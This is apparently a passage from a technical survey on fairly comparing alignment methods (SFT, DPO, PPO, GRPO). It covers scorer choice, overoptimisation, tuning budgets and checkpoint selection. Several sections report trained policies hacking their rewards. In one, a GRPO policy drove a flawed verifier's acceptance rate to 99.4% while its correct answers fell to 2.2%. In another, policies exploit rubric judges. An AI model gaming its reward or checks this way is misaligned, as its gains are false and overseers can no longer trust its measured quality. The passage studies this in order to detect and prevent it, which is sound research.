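Some policies could still improve when allowed to move further from the reference model. In a separate set of runs, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122. The gold ratings need some caution, because in one of the best-rated policies of the matched comparison, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with and without reasoning. It chose the story from the policy trained without reasoning 42 times, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

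*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar problem with best-of-$n$. It used three reward models to select responses to 1,000 prompts, with $n$ up to 405. Of the three sets of selections, the standard Bradley–Terry model's received the highest normalised scores from the model that chose them but the lowest scores from the gold model.

For GRPO, the argument so far rests more on how the algorithm works than on a fitted law. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a group of four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one full of buzzwords mistakenly scores 20. The group mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets +1.66, and the update makes the good answer less likely.

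Subtracting the group mean is enough to cause this reversal, although Pan and colleagues blame the standardisation of rewards. RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would also give the good answer a negative advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the damage from a single outlier, because no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.73 for a group of four. It does more harm in groups of nearly equal responses, where it magnifies small errors. Pan and colleagues tested only how well reward models predict ratings, so the size of the effect in GRPO training remains unknown.

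*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the gold-model design to policies trained with Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that omits division by the standard deviation. The proxies and policies are Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the gold model is Skywork-8B or GPT-4.1 Nano. Every 50 steps, the experiment records the policy's gold win rate, its KL divergence and how often the proxy and gold models agree on pairs of the policy's latest responses. The agreement rate is especially useful because it can reveal that a proxy is losing accuracy on the policy's current text even while the proxy's scores are still rising.

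## Choosing which reward model scores the results

A researcher comparing SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO may want to know which algorithm raises a given reward the most, or which produces the best responses. These may be different algorithms, because a policy can gain reward while its responses get worse. Whether the comparison measures reward or quality depends mainly on the *scorer* (the reward model or judge that assigns the final scores) and on how much each method has already used it.

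### Three arrangements

The option that takes the fewest resources is to score every policy's final responses with the *training reward model*, whose scores PPO and GRPO optimised. The results show how much each algorithm raised that reward on new prompts. They are good evidence of how well PPO and GRPO optimise but weak evidence of response quality, especially when PPO is compared with a method that never used the reward model.

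The researcher can instead use a *held-out scorer*, which played no part in training the policies, labelling their data or selecting their responses. No policy has trained on its mistakes, so its scores are better evidence of quality. The scores are still not conclusive, because a held-out scorer also makes mistakes and may share some with the training reward model.

A third arrangement adapts the gold-model experiment that Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimisation. A gold reward model labels the preference pairs and later scores all the policies. DPO trains on the pairs directly, while PPO and GRPO train against a proxy reward model fitted to them, so all three methods learn about the gold model only from the same labels. This arrangement can show which algorithm makes the best use of a fixed set of preferences, but not whether people would agree with the gold model.

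Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used this design to compare online and offline versions of IPO. They relabelled existing preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter gold model. The offline version trained on the new labels, and the online version trained against a 770-million-parameter proxy fitted to those labels. The gold model then compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy, which served only as a reference point. The baseline had trained directly on the gold model, so Tang and colleagues describe it as having privileged information.

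*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let some competing algorithms train on the gold model, which shows how much that access helps. Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large open reward model, labelled the preference pairs and scored the results. The starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, scored 5.28 on average, and DPO raised this to 5.50. RLOO beat DPO when it trained on Nemotron itself, reaching 5.62, but fell short of DPO, at 5.34, when it trained on a reward model learnt from the preference pairs. These differences are much larger than the variation across three runs.

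With a 70-billion-parameter policy, RLOO scored 5.80 when it had direct access to Nemotron, almost the same as DPO's 5.81, and 5.48 when it did not. Sun and colleagues ran the larger models only once. They also used a basic recipe for the learnt reward model, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

### How each method uses the scorer

*Exposure* is how much a method has used the scorer, or the data used to train it, before the comparison. The table shows each method's exposure when the training reward model is also the scorer.

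| Method | Use of the scorer before the comparison | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human demonstrations | None | None |
| SFT on demonstrations filtered by the scorer | The scorer chose which answers the policy imitates | Indirect |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | None, but the same pairs may have trained the scorer | None, or indirect through shared labels |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the scorer | The scorer chose the preferred response in each pair | Indirect, but affects every pair |
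| Best-of-$n$ | The scorer picks each final answer from $n$ candidates | Direct, at answering time |
| PPO | The scorer rates the policy's new responses throughout training | Direct and repeated |
| GRPO | The scorer rates several new responses per prompt throughout training | Direct and repeated |

How much each algorithm uses the reward model also matters. Labelling 100,000 pairs for DPO takes 200,000 scores, while GRPO needs 9.2 million with the settings in *DeepSeekMath*. PPO and GRPO also use the reward model to score the responses the policy writes as it learns, which standard DPO does not do.

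Best-of-$n$ changes no weights, but it uses a reward model to select answers, so scoring those answers with the same model inflates the result. With $n=16$, even random, normally distributed scores would show a gain of 1.77 standard deviations. The same problem occurs in machine translation when researchers generate several translations and keep the one that a quality metric rates highest. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) therefore used one metric only to select translations and evaluated them with several others.

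Exposure through shared data is easier to overlook. Suppose DPO and the scorer learn from the same human-labelled pairs, and the labellers often chose confident answers over correct ones. DPO makes the policy more confident, and the scorer gives it higher scores for that confidence. The SFT policy gets no such benefit. A different reward model trained on the same pairs would probably have the same bias, even if it wasn't used to train any of the policies.

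SFT can also be biased toward a reward model that selected its demonstrations. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in machine translation by training copies of one small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. Three copies were trained on examples selected by CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX respectively, and a fourth on a random sample. On English-to-Chinese translation, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. All three also scored every filtered model above the random one. Filtering therefore seems to have helped, but none of these metrics alone could provide a fair comparison of the filters.

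A judge can influence SFT even more directly by writing the demonstrations. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that, for most pairs of models tested, language-model judges strongly favoured students trained on text the judge had generated, even though the students' SFT loss contained no reward. The bias was larger for smaller students.

Another form of exposure comes from the scorer's base model, since the reward model and the policy often start from the same SFT checkpoint, as in the pipeline that *ODIN* (2024) describes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that reward models trained on different base models had systematically different values, even with identical data and settings. Two reward models built on the same base may therefore share biases even if their preference data differ.

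In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between reward and writing style. For each of 4,800 responses, they measured how typical it was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and compared this with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. These correlations are modest and may partly reflect real differences in quality. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model biased towards the style of a policy's base model may inflate that policy's scores.

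However, avoiding shared ancestry entirely could make training worse. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on one SFT policy with 17 reward models. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, even if it scored well on their benchmark. Developers therefore have good reason to build the training reward model from the policy's own checkpoint, which gives researchers good reason to build the held-out scorer from a different model.

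A reward model that started from the same checkpoint as the policies may be biased towards that checkpoint's style. This does not necessarily favour one policy over another, because all four benefit if they still write in that style. The benefit becomes unequal if, for example, DPO loses the style by training on pairs written by other models while PPO keeps it.

### Which errors cancel

For a policy $\pi$, let $S(\pi)$ be its average score, $Q(\pi)$ its average true quality on the same scale, and $e(\pi)$ the scorer's average error on its responses. Then

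$$S(\pi)=Q(\pi)+e(\pi),$$

and the measured difference between policies $A$ and $B$ is

$$S(A)-S(B)=\big[Q(A)-Q(B)\big]+\big[e(A)-e(B)\big].$$

If the scorer overrates both policies by 0.3, the second bracket is zero and the comparison is correct. A scorer with a large bias can therefore still rank policies accurately, as long as the bias is the same for all of them. But if it overrates $A$ by 0.8 and $B$ by 0.3, $A$ gets an undeserved advantage of 0.5, which averaging over more prompts does not remove.

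Scoring policies with the reward model they were trained on tends to inflate their scores unequally, because PPO and GRPO also reinforce responses that the reward model overrates. The error tends to be largest for the policy that was trained on the reward model most and optimised most strongly. A policy that made only a few cautious updates may have hardly any extra error, even if it used the same reward model.

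*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the reward for GRPO came from a program with known flaws that accepted or rejected each response. During training, the program's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The average error, the difference between these two rates, grew from 39 to 97 percentage points. All five random seeds showed the same pattern. Over half of the accepted responses were already wrong before GRPO began, so training could raise the error simply by making such responses more common. Exploits that a policy must first discover may spread more slowly.

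### An example with four policies

In this invented example, a researcher scores SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO policies with the training reward model and with a held-out scorer. The researcher standardises each scorer's results by subtracting the mean of the SFT policy's scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A standardised score of 1.50 therefore means that a policy's mean raw score is 1.5 SFT standard deviations above the SFT mean.

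| Scorer | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | 0 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Held-out scorer | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

GRPO falls from first to third. PPO still leads DPO slightly, but loses most of its apparent advantage. The DPO policy, which was not trained against either scorer, scores similarly under both.

If these differences are larger than sampling error, the change of rank is meaningful, because changing the unit of a scale cannot reverse an order. For example, doubling all the held-out scores gives 0, 1.10, 1.20 and 0.90, and GRPO is still third. If both average scores rose linearly with quality, they would rank the policies identically, so at least one scorer must treat the policies unequally.

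The scores alone aren't enough to tell which scorer is wrong. GRPO trained on one of them and scores much higher on it, as overoptimisation would produce. But the held-out scorer might also be biased against GRPO's responses, perhaps because they are long. The relation between the two scales could also be nonlinear. If the held-out scorer rates excellent responses only slightly above ordinary ones, a policy with a few excellent responses and many ordinary ones could lose its lead without having exploited the scorer it trained on.

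The raw gap of 1.05 between GRPO's two scores is harder to interpret, because an SFT standard deviation may not represent the same amount of quality under both scorers. If the held-out scorer is noisier and the noise doubles the standard deviation of its scores, the same real improvement looks half as large after standardisation. This could account for some of the gap.

To interpret the gap, the researcher has to calibrate the scales, as Gao and colleagues did for their proxies and gold model. Without a gold model, the researcher could rescale each scorer to fit human choices between pairs of responses. A one-point difference on either scorer would then correspond to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. But if the pairs contain only SFT responses, the rescaling may be wrong for the unusual responses that GRPO produces.

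Without calibration, the researcher can still compare two gains under the same scorer by taking their ratio, because the unit cancels. GRPO's gain over SFT is 2.5 times DPO's under the training reward model and about 0.8 times DPO's under the held-out scorer. The comparison assumes that each score rises linearly with quality.

### Measurements of the inflation

Several 2026 studies measure how a training judge's scores diverge from those of other judges. Many use rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. The training judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

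In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and three stronger models from different companies scored the same responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by GPT-4o-mini were rejected by all three stronger models. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

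Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, greatly reduced the problem. The rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the last checkpoint.

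The stronger judges also had a weakness, because they used the same rubrics as the training judge. They rated the trained model above the original when given the rubrics, but when Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges rate overall quality without a rubric, the original scored higher, even after training with the better judge. The gains came mostly from completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. A held-out scorer can therefore miss a problem if it uses the same instructions as the training reward model, even if its weights are unrelated.

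In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) found hardly any inflation in mathematics. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on rewards from each of five scorers, then had all five evaluate the same answers. He measured the share of problems for which a scorer accepted at least one of 32 attempts, and training raised that share by 28 to 33 percentage points. The five estimates of each model's gain differed by at most 1.1 points, whichever scorer had supplied the reward.

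The likely reason is that every scorer had the correct answer to compare with, which left little room for exploitable errors. An open-ended request has no such answer, so the agreement in mathematics is weak evidence about general helpfulness. In the same study, two language-model judges accepted at least one attempt on more than 95% of coding problems before training. After training, they measured gains of 0.2 to 1.4 points and ranked the trained models differently. When scores are this close to the maximum, a change of rank is weak evidence of exploitation.

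### The case for scoring with the training reward model

The training reward model is a legitimate scorer for comparing how well algorithms maximise reward. PPO and GRPO are designed to do this, and the model's score measures it directly. If both start from the same policy and use the same reward model, prompts and number of sampled responses, the one with the higher reward is the better optimiser under those conditions. A held-out model's score would also depend on whether the reward was worth maximising.

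Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, compare DPO with a new algorithm that trains on a reward model, but they acknowledge that DPO does not use the same information. They think the clean comparison is with PPO, using the same reward model, prompts and generation budget. They also consider GRPO a natural competitor when there are several responses per prompt.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the training reward in this way. It compares GRPO with a newer algorithm, DPPO, using the same Skywork reward model to train with both, and reports that DPPO raises the reward faster and further in two settings. This supports the claim that DPPO is the better optimiser. To measure response quality, the paper also reports results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a separate judge. *Back to Basics* also uses the training reward model's score to compare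 algorithms.

The low cost helps during training, when a researcher wants a score every few steps. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the held-out judge cost 20 to 25 times as much per token as the training judge. Cost matters less for the final comparison, because scoring four policies on 1,000 prompts takes only 4,000 scores.

The training reward also helps explain a poor result from another scorer. In the invented example, GRPO's score of 1.50 with the training reward model shows that the optimiser worked, so its low held-out score is probably due to a flawed reward or too much training. If GRPO had scored 0.20 with the training reward model and 0.15 with the held-out scorer, weak optimisation would be the more likely cause, and longer training or a higher learning rate might help.

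The defence fails when someone uses the training reward to claim that one algorithm produces better responses. The bias is obvious when comparing PPO with DPO, because only PPO trained on the reward model that scores the results. But the scores can be wrong by different amounts even when both policies trained on that model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. Two PPO runs that differed only in their penalty would therefore receive different training rewards at the same divergence, even though their responses were of about the same quality.

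Best-of-$n$ and PPO also differed, although both used the proxy directly. PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain than best-of-$n$ for the same gold gain, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. The same proxy score therefore corresponded to different gold scores for the two methods, and no fixed correction could have made their proxy scores comparable.

Yang and colleagues provide a closer test, because they trained all their policies with GRPO and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. They trained one policy in the standard way. For another, they randomly dropped about half of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion would not always earn reward. They scored both policies on separate evaluation prompts with the training judge and with a stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

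Over steps 400 to 600, the training judge gave the standard 8-billion-parameter science policy an average score of 87.6 and the other policy 86.9. The held-out judge gave them 50.4 and 57.4. A researcher who saw only the training judge's scores would have called the methods equal or slightly preferred the standard one, and would have missed the other policy's seven-point lead under the held-out judge.

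A constant bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores up or down, so it can't explain why the two judges' scores diverged during training. In the corresponding medical run, the standard policy's held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge continued to rise to 72%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out judge's errors might have changed as the policy changed, so they examined the responses and found that the standard policy's outputs had become repetitive and template-like.

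Dropping criteria is designed to prevent exploitation, so this experiment probably shows a larger difference than a typical comparison of PPO with GRPO would. It still shows that two policies trained with the same judge can earn nearly the same reward yet differ considerably in quality.

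## Giving each algorithm an equal chance in training

A policy's quality depends on its data, settings and training time as well as on its algorithm. If DPO gets better data than PPO, or PPO gets more careful tuning, the final scores reflect these differences as well as the difference between the algorithms, and even perfectly accurate scoring would not separate the effects.

### What to hold fixed

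A researcher can keep the following the same for every method:

- the base model and the SFT checkpoint
- the preference pairs and the training prompts
- the maximum length of prompts and responses
- the choice between training all the weights and training only a small set of added ones, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA)
- the software, numerical precision and optimiser.

Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built a training toolkit called AlignTune, describe how software can spoil a comparison. Unsloth, a library that speeds up fine-tuning, modifies the widely used Transformers library for the whole program. When both are in the same environment, two runs with identical settings can train differently if they load the libraries in different orders.

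Two programs can also implement the same algorithm differently. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of GRPO that divides neither by response length nor by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes it closer to Dr. GRPO than to the original. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had PPO generate responses to 512 prompts at once instead of 64, which cut training time from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1. This 0.6-point loss is almost as large as the average lead of 0.7 points the paper reports for PPO over DPO.

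Some differences in training are inherent to the algorithms. PPO and GRPO have to generate new responses during training, and in Ivison and colleagues' experiments this generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Adding new responses to DPO would turn it into a different algorithm, online DPO. A pass over the data also means something different for each method. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three passes over the pairs but PPO for only one pass over the prompts, because further passes didn't help PPO and occasionally made training collapse.

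### What counts as an equal budget

The algorithms use different resources, so a researcher can't equalise every resource at once. Common choices are to equalise the number of preference labels, generated responses or tuning runs, or the accelerator hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run). Ivison and colleagues' results for two 13-billion-parameter policies on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 rated, show how much the choice matters.

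| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 60,908 | 60,908 |
| Responses generated in training | 0 | About 61,000 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 72 hours, plus 10 for the reward model |
| Gain over SFT, average of benchmarks | 4.2 points | 5.4 points |

PPO made better use of the labels, gaining 1.2 points more than DPO from the same labeled pairs. But DPO gained 0.47 points per hour of training and PPO gained 0.07, so DPO looks about seven times as time-efficient. Someone who pays people for labels and has idle chips would prefer PPO, while someone with a large free dataset and few chips would prefer DPO.

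Gain per hour does not show what DPO would achieve with 82 hours, because training on the same pairs for longer soon stops helping. A researcher would more realistically spend the extra time on tuning, and could try about nine DPO configurations in the time one PPO run takes. A comparison therefore cannot give both algorithms the same accelerator hours and the same number of tuning runs.

Counting generated responses is useful for comparing PPO, GRPO and online DPO, but the count is ambiguous because GRPO trains on every response in a group, whereas online DPO may generate several and train on only two. More responses also don't always help. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained GRPO on mathematics with groups of 4, 8 and 12 responses, accuracy on a 500-problem test was 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6%, respectively.

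Money is another possible unit, especially when methods use different kinds of data. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) compares SFT with preference training by the cost of annotation and assumes other costs are equal. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled preference pair costs about $1.30, while a pair that language models write and label costs about one cent for helpfulness data and two cents for summaries. A thousand dollars buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

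Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT followed by DPO. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human-labelled pairs, the best human dataset beat the highest score from synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it did not do so for any of them on summarisation. A comparison that gives SFT 10,000 human demonstrations and DPO 10,000 synthetic pairs therefore spends far more on SFT's data, even though both algorithms get the same number of examples.

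The number of labels is usually the best quantity to equalise across algorithms, because the labels carry the information about what people want. Reporting the generated responses, hours and tuning runs beside the scores lets readers decide how much weight to give each.

### Giving every method the same information

In a *same-information* comparison, the reward model for PPO and GRPO learns from the same preference pairs as DPO. Ivison and colleagues did this with five preference datasets. They cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, trained DPO directly on each dataset, and trained PPO against a reward model fitted to that dataset, using prompts from the same source. PPO had the higher average score for all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Because both methods used the same labels, a better dataset can't explain the difference.

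The size of the reward model can still make the comparison unfair. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, PPO's average rose from 62.2 to 62.8. Both reward models were trained on the same labeled pairs, but the larger one had more knowledge from pretraining. For a strict comparison, the reward model should start from the same checkpoint as the policies.

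PPO can also train on prompts that have no labels. Ivison and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62% with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set. This is a practical advantage, but it needs a separate experiment because it doesn't show which algorithm learns more from a given set of pairs.

Other designs equalise access to a reward model instead of access to labels:

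| Design | What DPO trains on | What PPO or GRPO trains on | Main remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labels | The original pairs | Scores from a reward model fitted to those pairs | The loss, the use of new responses and the reward model's errors |
| Same reward model, offline DPO | Pairs that the reward model labelled beforehand | The reward model's scores for new responses | The loss and the use of new responses |
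| Same reward model, online DPO | New pairs that the reward model labels during training | The reward model's scores for new responses | The loss |

The designs with a shared reward model make sense when a good reward model already exists. They remove PPO and GRPO's disadvantage of having to learn the reward from limited pairs, but they also expose DPO to the reward model's mistakes. Only the design with online DPO comes close to comparing the losses alone.

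Lanchantin and colleagues ran offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO with the same reward model (Athene-RM-8B), 1,000 user prompts and software. Their starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a length-controlled win rate of 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Offline DPO raised this to 53.2%, GRPO to 75.2% and online DPO to 83.1%. The online DPO result suggests that most of GRPO's 22-point lead over offline DPO came from training on new responses. Without that result, a reader might have credited the lead to GRPO's loss.

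Online training did not require fresh weights at every step. Semi-online DPO, in which the model generating the responses received the latest weights only every ten steps, still reached 81.6%. The ranking of online DPO and GRPO is less certain. With GPT-4o as the judge on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests, GRPO led online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4.

The SFT policy is also at a disadvantage if it is the checkpoint the other methods started from, because it hasn't been trained on the preference data. DPO might then beat it only because the preferred responses are good text, especially if a stronger model wrote them. To test this, the researcher can train a second SFT policy on the preferred responses as extra demonstrations. If DPO beats that policy too, the rejected responses probably contributed something.

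Banerjee and colleagues ran SFT on the preferred responses from the pairs, then ran DPO on the full pairs, starting from the resulting checkpoint. Both stages used the same annotations, so the difference between the two checkpoints measures what DPO adds to imitation of the preferred responses. When the shared SFT checkpoint was trained on other data, it is best to report both that checkpoint and the one further trained on the preferred responses, because comparison with the original shows the total gain from the preference data.

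### Tuning each method properly

Poor hyperparameters can lower a model's performance by more than the algorithm raises it. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained DPO policies with a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best configuration scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which means it would win about 84% of comparisons between the two. The best configuration was only 176 points above the SFT checkpoint, and the worst configurations scored below that checkpoint. A researcher who chose a poor learning rate could conclude that DPO makes the model worse.

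Settings from another study are not a safe substitute for tuning. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate rose as model size increased from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, then fell as it increased to 14 billion. They also found that the best settings for one preference dataset did not carry over to another. The best learning rate also depended on the evaluation. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was $4\times10^{-7}$ for chat quality and five times higher for a set of standard benchmarks.

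The *weak-baseline problem* arises when researchers tune their new method carefully but run the older one with default settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) documented it for pretraining optimisers. Several papers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only its learning rate in a common recipe. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup was only about 1.1 times. Pretraining is a different task, but researchers who compare fine-tuning methods have the same incentive, because a new method looks better beside a badly tuned rival.

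Giving every method the same hyperparameter values does not give each an equal chance, because the best values can differ between methods. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser. In alignment fine-tuning, the same KL coefficient can impose a different penalty in each method, so Lanchantin and colleagues used 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO in their chat experiments. Ivison and colleagues found that the best coefficient for PPO also depends on the reward model, and used 0.05 with the 13-billion-parameter reward model and 0.0325 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

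Each method therefore needs its own search range. *Pre-DPO* (2025) compares DPO with SimPO, a variant that uses no reference policy and averages log-probabilities over the length of each response. It searched $\beta$ from 0.005 to 1.0 for DPO and from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, two ranges that do not overlap. It first held the learning rate fixed while searching the other settings, then tried four learning rates with the best two combinations. This amounts to 15 configurations for DPO and 20 for SimPO, which has an additional setting to tune.

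Each method should get about the same number of configurations, because choosing the best of many noisy results favours the method with more attempts. Suppose every configuration of two methods is equally good and validation scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 16 configurations will look about 3.5 points better than it is, and the best of 4 about 2.1 points better. If the researcher reports these same validation scores as results, the method with 16 configurations gets an undeserved lead of about 1.5 points. Testing on fresh prompts removes the part of this error due to the choice of prompts, and retraining the winning configurations with new random seeds removes the part due to a lucky run.

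A workable minimum is a grid of three learning rates and three KL coefficients for each of PPO, GRPO and DPO, with more values if the best result lies at the edge of the grid. SFT has no KL coefficient, so its nine runs can vary the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO configurations was informative after 20–30% of training, so a researcher who lacks the compute for full runs can stop the worst configurations early.

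### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and the researcher has to choose one for the comparison. This choice requires validation prompts that appear neither in training nor in the *prompt suite*, the fixed set of prompts used for the final comparison. Choosing on the prompt suite would repeat the problem of the best of 16 configurations, because the checkpoint would be chosen partly for happening to suit those prompts. The researcher should also choose from the same number of checkpoints for every method.

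The measure used to choose a configuration matters as much as the prompts. DPO's loss on held-out pairs is a poor measure. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the configuration with the lowest held-out loss, its chat quality fell below the best configuration's by an average of 62% of the gap between the best and worst. For the smallest model, the configuration with the lowest loss had the worst chat quality.

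The training reward model's score is already available, but using it to choose checkpoints favours overoptimised ones, because the score can keep rising after quality has peaked. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ in Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning, choosing a checkpoint at a KL divergence of 80 nats instead of the best one at 20 loses 38% of the possible gain.

How this affects the comparison depends on which model assigns the final scores. If the training reward model does, PPO and GRPO look better than they are. If a held-out scorer does, they score lower than they could have, because the researcher has submitted poor checkpoints for them. DPO is affected less in either case if it has not trained on the training reward model's judgements.

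Lanchantin and colleagues ran into this problem when their policies learned to write longer answers because Athene-RM-8B favours length. They therefore chose checkpoints by length-corrected reward on 470 held-out prompts, and removed any prompts that overlapped with AlpacaEval. Correcting for length is sensible, but it does nothing about exploits that the researchers haven't noticed.

It is safer to choose checkpoints with a reward model or judge that was not used in training. The final comparison then needs a third scorer, because the one used to choose checkpoints is no longer held out.

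The best stopping point also depends on the measure. Ivison and colleagues continued one PPO run for three passes over the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score was still improving at the end, accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one pass, and performance on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, peaked after half a pass. Researchers should therefore use the same rule to choose a checkpoint for every method, and write it down before looking at the results.

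Learning-rate schedules can also make the comparison unfair. Most runs lower the learning rate towards zero, and the model often improves as the rate falls. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers could flip during this phase. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore not equivalent to the final checkpoint of a short one. If DPO does best after a quarter of a pass through the data, it is fairer to train it again with a schedule that ends there.

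### The OXRL study as an example of control

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) introduces OXRL, a framework for removing software differences from the comparison. All the algorithms share code for loading models, preparing data, training and evaluation, and adding a new algorithm requires only a new loss function. The study's approximately 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours, which Li estimates would cost $705.

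The main comparison covers eight algorithms and Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All training used the 7,473 problems in the GSM8K training set. The score was the percentage of the 1,319 test problems for which the model's final answer exactly matched the correct one, so the evaluation did not use a reward model. The framework supports PPO, but the results do not include it.

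SGRPO is GRPO with a loss for each token, and GSPO and CISPO are variants that work on whole responses. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible matching looks for a number elsewhere in the response.

| Algorithm | 1.5B, strict (%) | 7B, strict (%) | 7B, flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 75.8 | – |
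| SGRPO | 58.0 | – | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| GSPO | 39.6 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| CISPO | 5.2 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO ranked first and SimPO ranked last, excluding CISPO, whose training failed. At 7 billion, SimPO ranked first and SFT ranked last. Li concludes that rankings depend on scale and recommends testing algorithms at the model size they will be used with.

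The shared code controls well for software differences, but SFT trained on correct worked solutions, while DPO and related methods trained on pairs that the model itself had generated. SFT's lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore come from its data. The methods also used different amounts of compute, with SGRPO gaining 26.8 points in 2.8 GPU-hours and SFT gaining 23.2 points in 0.23 GPU-hours.

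All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and SimPO used $\beta=0.1$ with a target margin of $\gamma=0.5$. Under SimPO's loss, the target is for the preferred response's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$, or 5 nats. A typical token in the preferred response would therefore have to be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected response. With $\beta=2.0$, the lower end of the range in *Pre-DPO*, the same $\gamma$ requires a difference of only 0.25 nats. Li describes the settings as published defaults, but SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters could easily be due to the low $\beta$.

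#### Twenty variants of DPO

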